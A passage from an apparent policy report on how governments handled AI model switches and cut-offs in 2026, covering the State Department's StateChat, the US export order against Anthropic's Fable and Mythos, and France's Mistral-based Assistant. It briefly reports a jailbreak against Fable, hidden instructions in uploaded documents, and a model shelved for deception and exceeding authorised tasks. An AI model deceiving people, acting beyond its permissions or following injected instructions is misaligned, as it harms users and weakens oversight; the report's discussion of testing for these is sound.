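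The department may not have had to act so quickly. Trump demanded an immediate stop, but in the same post he allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War" that were using Anthropic's products "at various levels". NASA understood that it had six months. The State Department does not appear to have explained why it didn't take longer, but any official who kept Claude running in that first week would have taken a political risk.

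### What the new model didn't know

The Claude version of StateChat had training data up to June 2025, a source told Nextgov/FCW, while GPT-4.1's ended in May 2024. Defense One (2026) described the 13-month loss as at least temporary. The switch in March 2026 left the assistant about 22 months out of date, up from about nine.

A model whose training data ended in May 2024 had no information about the result of that November's US presidential election or the policies of the administration whose diplomats were using it. Its data also predated the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, so a junior officer who asked for background on Syria could have received a fluent answer that treated Assad as its current president.

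StateChat's connections to department documents would have reduced the problem. If a search based on the officer's question retrieved a recent cable from the region, the model could use it. But this works only if the search finds the right cable and the model relies on it over its training data. The older cutoff probably did the most harm on casual questions, when users didn't think to attach a document. It also gave users more to check. In the 2025 survey, regular users who saved no time had already complained about the quality of answers and the time spent verifying them.

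The internal document mentioned the new cutoff, so readers could allow for it. Changes in how a model follows instructions are harder to describe in a notice. Suppose a consular officer had built an assistant on Claude that turned interview notes into a standard report and always flagged contradictions in an applicant's story. Given the same instructions, GPT-4.1 might have flagged contradictions less often, and the reports would have looked just as complete. The officer would have had at most a week to move the assistant and notice the difference.

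The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* called GPT-4.1 outdated. The department may have chosen the model because it was already available in the department's systems. StateChat uses Microsoft technology, and Microsoft was then also moving many users of its separate government cloud to GPT-4.1. A newer model might have needed a new security review, which the department could hardly have finished in a week.

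### No reported regression test

Neither Nextgov/FCW's report nor the department's statement mentions a regression test or safety check before the switch, and no results appear to be public. The department may still have run one. StateChat was designed to work with multiple models, so the team may have tested GPT-4.1 months earlier. Such a test would have been useful evidence about the model in general, but not about the custom assistants that staff had written for Claude.

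The department's playbook recommends three kinds of tests for each major prototype release: functional tests (including regression tests), tests of the AI's accuracy and security, and trials by prospective users. Before StateChat's launch, independent evaluators examined it across ten categories of risk. Replacing the model can change every answer the tool gives, so it deserves at least as much testing as a new release.

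A week was too short to repeat all of that. By the calculation in the USAi example, comparing two versions on one kind of failure takes about 150 hours of grading, so ten kinds would take about 1,500. To finish in the five working days between the directive and the deadline for custom assistants, the department would have needed about 38 people grading full-time.

Removing Claude also made later regression testing harder, because such a test needs the old model's answers and the department could no longer generate them on its own platform. If the team had saved a set of test prompts with Claude's graded answers, it could have tested GPT-4.1 against them at any time, with half the grading work. Without those answers, it could judge whether GPT-4.1 was good enough but not whether it was worse than Claude.

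The change could have made StateChat more or less safe. GPT-4.1 might have been better than Claude at refusing to reveal personal data but worse at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a document from a foreign ministry. StateChat's standing instructions might also have worked differently on a model they weren't written for. An agency that changes models without testing the new one doesn't know which safeguards have become weaker, so it can't warn staff about them or add filters where they're needed.

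Normal model retirements allow more time than the directive did. If the department used Anthropic's own service, it would have had to replace Sonnet 4.5 by the end of November even without the directive, but it would have had two months to prepare.

### Agencies that used Claude directly

The directive also affected agencies that used Anthropic's own products. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* compares several of them.

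| Agency | How it used Claude | What it did after the directive |
|---|---|---|
| State | In StateChat and custom assistants | Moved StateChat to GPT-4.1 |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Enterprise version of Claude, across the department | Disabled access immediately, then described this as temporary |
| Treasury | Coding by about 100 engineers | Moved them to OpenAI's and Google's tools, and began testing xAI's Grok |
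| Office of Personnel Management | Early trial for summaries, drafting and decision support | Stopped shortly after the announcement |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and another in planning | Evaluated its systems, with six months to finish |

Staff at HHS lost access to the product, including its interface, and presumably couldn't open drafts or conversations they had left there until access returned. StateChat's users kept the same interface, and because the department runs it, changing the model did not have to affect their stored work.

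HHS was more cautious about replacing Claude. In an email on the Monday after the directive, it told its divisions to identify their dependence on Claude and possible alternatives, but not to make changes yet. That gave its technical teams a chance to plan a replacement before they had to use it, but staff went without Claude in the meantime. However, The Decoder, citing Reuters, listed HHS among the agencies switching to competitors such as OpenAI.

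In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a part of HHS, was using the commercial version of Claude with the vendor's standard settings, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's public-health work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. An in-house team would probably also have needed Anthropic's help to adapt the model.

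Treasury's spokesman said its migration "has proceeded easily". That is plausible for programmers, who can run code to see whether it works, but diplomats have no equivalent test for a paragraph about a coalition government.

Some agencies may not have known everywhere they used Claude. FedScoop reviewed 20 agencies' AI inventories for 2025 and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. This was almost certainly an undercount, because Treasury's inventory didn't mention Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs reached Claude through a security product from Andesite AI, which used Amazon's cloud. A model gateway would not have helped there, because an agency can only redirect requests that pass through its own gateway.

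### The courts and the return of Claude

Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found that the government had likely violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising the government's contracting position. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California barred the defendant agencies from enforcing the directive or any action they had taken in response to it.

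Lin delayed the order for seven days to let the government appeal, which it did on 2 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The next day, GSA announced that it was restoring Anthropic's earlier status on USAi and the purchasing schedule, five weeks after removing it. By 6 April, federal workers who had lost access to Claude for Government were learning they could log in again, as Swift (2026) reported in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*.

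The injunction lifted the ban but did not require any agency to use Claude. An agency that had rewritten its assistants for GPT-4.1 in March would have had to change and retest them to switch back. Switching back also carried some risk, because the government's appeal might have restored the ban.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company and denied it due process. MeriTalk reported that the ruling also covered eight other agencies' final orders to stop using Anthropic's products, including the State Department's. Lin ruled in the government's favour on agencies that had taken only interim measures. HHS is not among the eight, possibly because it had called its shutdown temporary.

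The government's case had weakened by then. The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic might use privileged access to poison Claude or alter it after delivery. It later conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it couldn't trust the company. So by the government's own account, GPT-4.1 was not technically safer than Claude. The government ended up identifying no technical danger specific to Claude that might have justified skipping some tests to remove it.

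The dispute continued after the ruling. On 3 September, Michael posted that Anthropic "is still a designated supply chain risk" at the Pentagon and among its contractors. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) explains that he was probably referring to a separate designation under another law, which Anthropic was challenging in a different court. Meanwhile, civilian agencies were buying Claude again. The Federal Communications Commission had placed orders in May and July, and the Energy Department's top technology official said "everybody wants" it.

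### Which model StateChat runs now

The State Department does not appear to have announced whether it restored Claude to StateChat, and no public source seems to name the current model. In October 2026, Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, a sponsored page for a webcast with StateChat's product owner, did not name a model but reported that the department had trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI.

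StateChat has probably stopped using GPT-4.1. Microsoft was due to retire that model from its commercial cloud on 14 October, and its government cloud normally follows. If the department was using GPT-4.1 through Microsoft and the date held, it had to change models again about seven months after the first change. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that newer OpenAI models had become available for government work by August, but through ChatGPT Enterprise, a separate product.

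The department's records should include the model's name even if the public doesn't know it. Someone investigating a mistaken briefing from early March 2026 would need to know whether Claude or GPT-4.1 wrote it.

### Who decides when to switch

The episode is good evidence for a multi-model design. StateChat kept running after it lost its model, while HHS's Claude users lost their service as well and had to turn to other tools. A source with direct knowledge of the system told FedScoop that the directive validated the department's decision to build on several models. If StateChat had worked only with Claude, the team would have had to shut it down or rebuild it in a hurry.

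But the people who ran StateChat did not choose when or why to change its model. The vendor was still willing to supply the State Department when the US government ended the arrangement over a dispute about another department's work. Owning the interface protected StateChat's operators more from a vendor's decisions than from the president's. Contingency plans for AI services tend to cover a vendor that goes bankrupt, raises its prices or withdraws a product, rather than a decision by the customer's own government.

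A gateway may even make such orders easier to give. A department has a strong practical reason to ask for more time if replacing a model would shut down a tool used at nearly every embassy. That argument is much weaker if a gateway keeps the tool working, and the remaining problems, such as missed caveats and outdated facts, are harder to show a minister or a judge.

The department could prepare for another sudden switch with fairly little effort. It could keep a few hundred real tasks with graded answers from its current model, run them on the designated backup every month, and have the owners of important custom assistants test those assistants on both models. The team would then know the backup's weaknesses before a switch on short notice and could tell users on the first day which tasks to avoid. The department could also move a few hundred users first and watch for problems, if whoever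 ordered the change allowed even a few days.

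## The June 2026 US order that switched off two Anthropic models worldwide

Three months after the State Department lost access to Claude, the US government used export control law, which limits what American companies may supply to foreigners, to bar every foreign national from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all customers for nearly three weeks. An order like this can cut off a foreign ministry's AI assistant even if the US has no dispute with that ministry's government.

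### From release to return

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. By then it was late Friday evening in London and Saturday morning in Tokyo and Canberra. A government that depended on Fable would have had the weekend to find a replacement, provided it had staff on call to notice the outage.

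Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable was still off when the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored it on its own platforms the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos at first returned only for US organisations the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

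Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout.

### The jailbreak and Anthropic's reply

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026).

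Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos unusual. It tested older and weaker models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and they found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this, companies could hardly release new ones.

Mishcon de Reya, in *Who pulls the plug* (2026), saw a contradiction between Anthropic promoting the model as exceptionally powerful and then playing down what the jailbreak could get from it. Both claims can be true if the safeguards still blocked the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of those abilities. But on the day of release, a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute had reported "substantial progress" towards one, according to The Stack.

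The public evidence mostly supports Anthropic on the Amazon finding, though much of it comes from Anthropic. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading. The government does not appear to have published its own assessment, so a foreign ministry had no independent way to judge whether the tool it had lost was dangerous.

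Fable also behaved differently when it came back. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained that Fable now refused basic biology questions. A health agency that had tested Fable on 11 June would have had to test it again in July, even though the model had the same name. Version pinning would not have helped, because the new filter is separate from the model.

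### No documented loss of a civil service assistant

No government assistant appears to have run either model and lost service. Japan's Gennai offered Claude Sonnet and Haiku in May, and the State Department had already moved StateChat to GPT-4.1. Australia's GovAI Chat offered Claude, but there is no sign that it offered Fable. Singapore's position is less certain because OGP doesn't publish which model Pair uses, though Anthropic's data retention rule would have made Fable difficult to adopt.

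Timing probably explains much of this. Fable had been on sale for three days, while StateChat's security authorisation took about a year. Slow approval, which officials often complain about, protected them here. The risk is greater for software that automatically adopts a vendor's latest model, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns about in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. An agency that bought such a product could have depended on Fable without deciding to use it.

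Some public bodies lost access for security work. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the order cut off NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. It also says ENISA was still negotiating for access days earlier, so the agency may not have had access yet. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said the ban stopped Britain's AI Security Institute from helping Anthropic fix the weaknesses that worried Washington. Parts of the US National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos in June, but Nextgov/FCW connected this with the Pentagon's supply chain dispute, so the export order may not have been the cause.

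### How an export rule could reach a foreign ministry

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Commerce cited two legal grounds in its letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Yet Commerce applied the licence requirement to foreigners everywhere, which the law firm calls unprecedented.

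The order bound Anthropic, so Commerce didn't need authority over the foreign customers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations define foreign persons to include organisations not incorporated in the United States. A Japanese ministry would have fallen under the order both as an organisation and through its staff. Only Anthropic could have applied for the licence, and the ministry would have had to wait for the result.

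Whether Commerce had this power is disputed. Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Fable users receive only the model's answers, not its weights. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

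One argument for the government is that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon. Another is that a foreign company could copy some of Fable's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on a large number of Fable's answers. *Harvard Law Review* finds the distillation argument weak, because the same rules don't treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes recover the source code from it.

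Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether remote access counts as an export. A ministry planning its next assistant has to assume that Commerce could impose similar controls by letter again.

Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that the US government was not targeting Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans, and turned to export control because they had no other legal power ready to use. That seems the most likely explanation, but if barring foreigners is the quickest legal way to stop a worrying model, other governments can still lose access over a problem that has nothing to do with them.

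An in-house assistant might have made a narrower order workable, because the agency that runs it knows who each user is. A US agency could have blocked its own foreign staff and kept the service running for everyone else, if Anthropic and Commerce had accepted its checks. The 26 June exemption went further and cleared whole organisations, including their foreign employees.

### What the choice of hosting would have changed

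| Where the model runs | What happened in June 2026 | What is still untested |
|---|---|---|
| On its maker's service | Anthropic cut off all users within hours | Whether courts would uphold an order on remote access |
| On a cloud region inside the customer's country | AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft customers lost Fable too | Whether a host outside US control could keep a vendor model running |
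| On the government's machines, from downloaded open weights | The order did not cover any open-weight model | Whether the US could restrict later versions, updates or support |

Buying through a cloud company did not protect customers from the shutdown. Anthropic restored its own platforms first, and cloud customers waited a little longer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists two versions of its service on Google Cloud, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google. The choice between them affects who handles the prompts, but both companies are American, so the Commerce Department could send an order to either.

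A rule that models must run onshore, like Australia's for GovAI Chat, would probably not have helped either. The licence requirement also covered transfers within a foreign country, so moving Fable to a data centre in Sydney would not have taken it outside the order. Nobody has tested an arrangement in which a local company runs a US vendor's model on machines the vendor can't reach. The company could physically keep the model running, but it might breach its contract or US law, and it would still need the vendor for updates.

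Downloaded weights offer much stronger protection, as the Australian case suggested. They are also safer legally, because US export rules exempt software that is already widely available. But Commerce could try to control a new model before its maker publishes the weights, which would leave the ministry with an increasingly outdated model.

The same independence makes safety problems harder to fix. When Anthropic added its filter, every Fable user got it. If researchers found a serious jailbreak in an open-weight model, each ministry would have to notice the report, build or buy its own filter and test it. Nobody could recall the copies that attackers had already downloaded.

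### Reactions from allies and legislators

Downing Street spent days asking the White House to exempt Britain. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Tom Tugendhat, a Conservative MP, said Britain could not continue like this "and remain sovereign".

The European Commission said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. Brussels then held talks with the White House about regaining access, because Anthropic was not free to restore it.

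In France, politicians from the far left to the far right called for more independence from American technology. On 15 June, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) argued that a foreign "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical. It proposed more European computing power and frontier model research, and measures to strengthen the supply of European AI and demand for it.

American legislators mostly objected to the process. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Commerce for its evidence, its criteria for restoring access, and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, reminded AI companies that his bureau still had "tools at our disposal", S&P Global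 (2026) reported. He also said that the government had made its own assessment of the risks, but that other departments had not reviewed the order because no such review was required. An ally's diplomats could therefore persuade the State Department without gaining any formal say in the decision.

No government appears to have changed its procurement rules and cited the order as the reason. Britain had already announced its £500 million Sovereign AI Fund when Mishcon de Reya mentioned it on 14 June. The firm advised customers to check their contracts, since most AI vendors can suspend service to comply with regulation. A notice clause like GSA's would not have helped, because Anthropic had no notice.

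### When vendors withhold their own models

Vendors also hold models back themselves, sometimes at a government's request. In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers that the US government had approved, then released it more widely in July.

In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Few ministries could have found those faults themselves, and an agent that exceeds its permissions could do serious damage in a benefits system. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

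On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

Decisions to withhold a new model are much easier for a public service to cope with than the June order, because they don't interrupt anything already in use. They can still disrupt an agency's plans. If a tax office's current model retires in March and the vendor holds back the successor the office planned to use, the office would have to move to a model already on the market, then perhaps test and move again a few months later.

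Governments also have little control over how long such a pause lasts. An agency can ask a vendor to keep an old model available while it waits for a new one, but it would be wise to negotiate this before needing it.

### Safety benefit against continuity of service

The June order had some safety benefit. It put pressure on Anthropic to fix the jailbreak quickly, and the company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. If officials were right about the danger, the order also kept attackers from using Fable during those weeks, though they lost very little if Anthropic was right that other models could do the same work.

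Those harmed by the order included people trying to improve security. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders from partner countries. A French hospital's security team is more likely to have lost a useful tool than a criminal who could switch to another model.

The disruption to a civil service would have depended on its backup. An assistant that ran only on Fable would have been down for 12 working days. One with a gateway could have moved to Opus 4.8 on the Monday, though Greenberg Traurig cautions that a replacement may need its own review of data handling and validation. A small loss of quality for three weeks would be tolerable in letters and summaries. A tool that checks hospital software for security holes would be harder to replace, and such tools benefit most from the strongest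 model.

Governments should be able to stop a dangerous model quickly, even though doing so will disrupt some services. This order is harder to justify because Commerce sorted users by nationality instead of risk and gave allies no warning. It could have exempted trusted organisations from the start, as it did for Mythos two weeks later, and counted allied governments among them. Washington would then have had to trust those governments to control their own users, and an in-house assistant with proper accounts and logs would make that control easier to demonstrate.

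## France: one sovereign assistant for the civil service

Four days after the US order cut off Fable and Mythos, France announced that its civil servants would share the Assistant, a chat tool from the interministerial digital directorate (DINUM) built on a model from the French company Mistral. France had earlier tried to build a common assistant, Albert, on open-weight models. Its experience helps distinguish between two ways of avoiding American providers, buying from a domestic company and running downloaded models on the state's own machines.

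### The announcement of 16 June

Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu promised a common "sovereign" assistant for all state employees, according to Xinhua's *La France va doter ses agents publics d'un outil d'IA "souverain" (PM)* (2026). The assistant is part of a plan called "Notre IA" ("Our AI"), according to Clubic's *L'État dévoile comment il compte utiliser l'IA pour simplifier tous vos courriers* (2026).

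Lecornu also announced an extra €655 million of public money for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot*, described the Assistant as the headline use of that sum, but very little of it seems to be for the Assistant. Xinhua reported that the money would support infrastructure, computing power, research and companies through France 2030, a public investment programme. The Assistant should cost about €700,000 to install, or 70 cents for each of a million employees, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026). The €700,000 probably leaves out much of the running cost, because the finance ministry alone had set aside up to €129,849 for its part in a trial with 10,000 users.

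The government launched the Assistant for about a million state employees that day, according to Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026). Modern Ghana describes this as the start of a roll-out and puts the whole civil service at 2.6 million. In July, Antoine Valentin, a member of parliament, wrote that the government was aiming for the end of 2026. There appears to be no public count of users since the launch. According to DINUM's *L'Assistant*, 10,000 users sent more than half a million messages in the first six months of the trial. That is about two messages per user per week.

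Lecornu said France should not "depend on the goodwill of certain partners" who could cut off access to AI. *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reported that the minister for the civil service, David Amiel, also touched on Anthropic's case in an interview about the plan. The order gave ministers a vivid argument for the plan, but it can't have been the main reason for it, because they had been preparing it for months. DINUM signed its agreement with the finance ministry on the Mistral trial in November 2025, and the two planned to use the results to guide purchases from mid-2026. In April, DINUM (2026) was already promoting a move away from non-European technology in a press release.

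### Who builds it and where it runs

Under the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), DINUM provided the assistant for the trial, using "Mistral Medium V3" or a higher model. Mistral Medium V3 is proprietary, so the state can't simply download it. The model ran on dedicated machines from Outscale, a French cloud company owned by Dassault Systèmes. Those machines had SecNumCloud status, a security qualification from France's cybersecurity agency.

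The host for the full service is less certain. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, Valentin complained that the government had not disclosed the host and asked whether it was SecNumCloud-certified. The host is probably still Outscale, since DINUM told an Assemblée nationale inquiry that it was building the government's shared AI services with Outscale and Mistral.

France's hosting criteria go beyond Australia's onshore rule. DINUM's *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026) teaches staff to account for the US CLOUD Act by checking the supplier's home country, owners and subcontractors as well as the location of the servers.

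Even so, the Assistant depends on an American company for web search. It uses Brave Search, according to DINUM's *Guides pratiques*. If an official asks about a planned tax change with web search on, the query sent to Brave could reveal something about the plan, even if the draft never leaves Outscale.

The government will use other tools alongside the Assistant. The armed forces have their own platform, GenIAl, and the government plans to give the justice and interior ministries access to its technology for sensitive data. DINUM says the ministries' own tools are converging with the shared ones in 2026.

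### What happened to Albert

Albert was the state's first attempt at a common assistant. In December 2023 ministers presented early results from a trial of generative AI in public services, according to *Intelligence artificielle* (Ministère de la Transformation et de la Fonction publiques, 2023). The following year the government announced that Albert would become the standard tool for all public staff. Albert ran on open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 and some Mistral models, according to *Albert* (DualMedia).

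Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*, a review by three government inspectorates, that the general roll-out "has not materialised". No results from Albert's own trials appear to be public, so it is hard to tell whether the problem was the models, the interface or the funding. Across the wider government, the inspectors found too little computing power, obsolete systems, and scattered projects that left existing capacity underused, which suggests that resources were part of the problem. From 2023 to 2025 DINUM committed €8.7 million to AI, less than half of what the national employment agency, France Travail, committed. Several ministries meanwhile built separate chat tools that did much the same things.

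DINUM dropped the plan to make Albert everyone's assistant but kept the service for developers. Albert API gives government applications access to a range of open models, and DINUM regularly updates the list, according to its *Modèles disponibles*. This division is sensible because a team that uses a model to sort letters can test it on letters, and a small model may be good enough. A general assistant has to handle whatever a million people type, and users will compare it with ChatGPT.

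### The four controls

| Power | The Assistant, on Mistral's proprietary model | Open weights on machines the state runs |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the logs | DINUM runs the interface; any copies at Mistral or Outscale depend on their contracts | The state can hold every record and decide how long to keep it |
| Changing the model | DINUM can choose among the versions that Mistral and the host offer | The state can keep one version indefinitely |
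| Setting safety rules | Mistral trains the model; DINUM can add instructions and filters | The state can also retrain the model, if the licence allows it |
| Testing | DINUM can test the models it has access to | The state can also inspect the weights and always rerun an old version |

DINUM must hold at least some telemetry on the Assistant, since it has counted messages and uploaded documents. For important decisions, such as refusing a benefit, it also tells officials to record which tool they used, what the AI proposed, what they decided and why. This is better than Australia's advice to export a chat "if needed". But DINUM doesn't tell officials to record the prompt or the model version, and an appeal could depend on either.

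The wording "V3 or higher" lets DINUM adopt improvements without rewriting the agreement, but it doesn't commit anyone to keeping the old version available while ministries test the new one.

Using a French host doesn't guarantee a stable model either. Scaleway, another French cloud company, warns customers that when it removes a model, it may redirect their requests to a similar one but can't promise similar answers. An application would keep working, so its owner might not notice the change.

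Buying from Mistral makes a sudden American shutdown much less likely, but it leaves the Assistant with a single model supplier, which could raise its prices, drop a model or run into financial trouble. The host is easier to replace. In *OUTSCALE enriches its offering with Mistral Embed & Mistral Medium on SecNumCloud*, Deun calls Outscale the only cloud operator qualified under version 3.2 of the SecNumCloud standard, but a competitor, Numspot, is also working with Mistral to offer its models. A second host would not help if Mistral withdrew the licence.

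Mistral eventually aims to give all 5.7 million public servants access to Le Chat, its own chat product, according to the company's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026). Mistral would then supply the interface as well as the model. Amue's *MISTRAL ESR* (2026) reports that universities have been trying Le Chat and Mistral Medium 3.1 this year.

Cunéo and colleagues recommend standard contract clauses on skills and data ownership to protect the government's ability to leave a supplier. DINUM already has both the Assistant and Albert API, so it could also connect one of the API's open models to the Assistant as a backup.

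### What running open weights would involve

A supplier cannot retire a model whose weights the state has downloaded, so the state could keep the version it used for a disputed decision and run it again years later.

Individual ministries may not get this benefit if a central body runs the model for them. DINUM's *URL de base & versioning* still marks the deprecation policy and grace period for Albert API as "to be checked". A ministry that uses the API depends on DINUM's timetable much as it would on a company's, though it can complain to another part of the same government.

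France could also use some American open-weight models without relying on continued American permission. For example, Cloud Temple, a French host, offers OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on machines in France under a licence that permits commercial use and modification. However, OpenAI and its competitors keep their strongest models closed.

The state's engineers would have to do several jobs that a vendor normally does, including patching the software that serves the model and protecting stored conversations. State-run systems can still be breached. Modern Ghana reported that a cyberattack on the agency that issues French identity documents affected the data of nearly 12 million people.

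Someone would also have to look for misuse, because no company monitors for abuse when the state runs the model itself. DINUM holds all the logs, so it could check them, but it would need software to scan them, people to read the alerts, and rules on when staff may open a colleague's conversation.

DINUM warns that a document uploaded to the Assistant can contain hidden instructions to the model. Users uploaded more than 150,000 documents in the Assistant's first six months, about 15 per user. A team that runs its own model has to try such attacks itself and add a filter if they work. Cunéo and colleagues recommend red-teaming by staff, experts and users' representatives before any launch. INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security that France set up in 2025, could do the specialised testing, but it does not appear to have published an assessment of the Assistant.

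A basic chat tool would need less hardware than one might expect. At the trial's rate of about 50 messages per user in six months, a million users would send 100 million a year, or about 15 per second over 230 eight-hour working days. Cloud Temple reports that gpt-oss-120b generates 104 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer takes about five seconds. The state would therefore need capacity to generate about 75 answers at once on average, and several times that on a busy morning. Long documents would add to this load, and agents that take dozens of steps per task could multiply it. Most of the chips would come from American companies, so France could have trouble expanding the service if the United States restricted their export.

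### How much weaker is the model?

There is little public evidence on the gap. The government does not appear to have published a 2026 test comparing Mistral Medium's capability or safety with that of current models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The closest evidence is a survey question in *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), an evaluation of the trial by the government's public transformation directorate (DITP). Of the testers who responded at the finance and justice ministries, 57% thought other generative AI tools met their needs better. One said that ChatGPT's answers were more complete and better structured.

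That result shows that DINUM has a problem but doesn't identify the cause. The testers compared whole products, so they may have wanted a feature of ChatGPT's interface that DINUM's assistant lacked, or disliked short answers that DINUM could lengthen with a new instruction. Most had used AI before the trial and may have preferred what they knew. A blind comparison like Japan's would help isolate the effect of the model itself, though neither method is a good test of safety.

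The Assistant was still useful. Three-quarters of respondents said it helped in their job, and 65% would recommend it. DITP also ran a small experiment in which volunteers did one task with the Assistant and another without it, and two independent markers graded the work:

| Task | Time without AI | Time with AI | Mark out of 20 without AI | Mark out of 20 with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying to an email chain | 21 minutes | 19 minutes | 14.14 | 15.09 |
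| Summarising a six-page document | 33 minutes | 28 minutes | 14.15 | 15.43 |

Only 33 people took part in these sessions, and DITP warns against generalising from them. Nobody did the tasks with a frontier model, so the experiment is stronger evidence for having an assistant than for choosing this one.

DINUM could measure the gap between Mistral Medium and two or three frontier models without exposing state secrets. It could have each model summarise a few hundred published audit reports and parliamentary documents, then ask officials to grade the summaries without knowing which model wrote them. To test safety, it could hide instructions in copies of the same documents and count how often each model followed them.

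### Whether to accept a weaker model

The threat of another shutdown is a weaker argument for the Assistant than ministers suggest, at least for ordinary drafting. Suppose staff work 230 days a year, and a frontier provider's service fails for 12 of them, as Fable did in June, with no backup. The service would be unavailable about 5% of the time, but it would still save more time over the year than the Assistant if it saved at least 5.5% more on the days it worked. A gateway with a backup model would lower that threshold.

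The calculation changes if a cut-off lasts for months or comes during an emergency, or if a ministry has built the model into a service that can't stop. It also leaves out control over data. DINUM wants state data to stay off servers that the state doesn't control, and a frontier model with 30-day retention would conflict with that even if it never failed. For notes on a confidential negotiation, it seems reasonable to accept a slightly worse summary in order to keep the data under state control.

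Supporters can also argue that without the Assistant, civil servants would often use personal ChatGPT accounts. One survey found that 40% of local authority staff used AI tools without permission, and Cunéo and colleagues believe that only an official tool will quickly end unauthorized use. In the trial, 56% of respondents said they used non-sovereign tools less often at work because of the Assistant.

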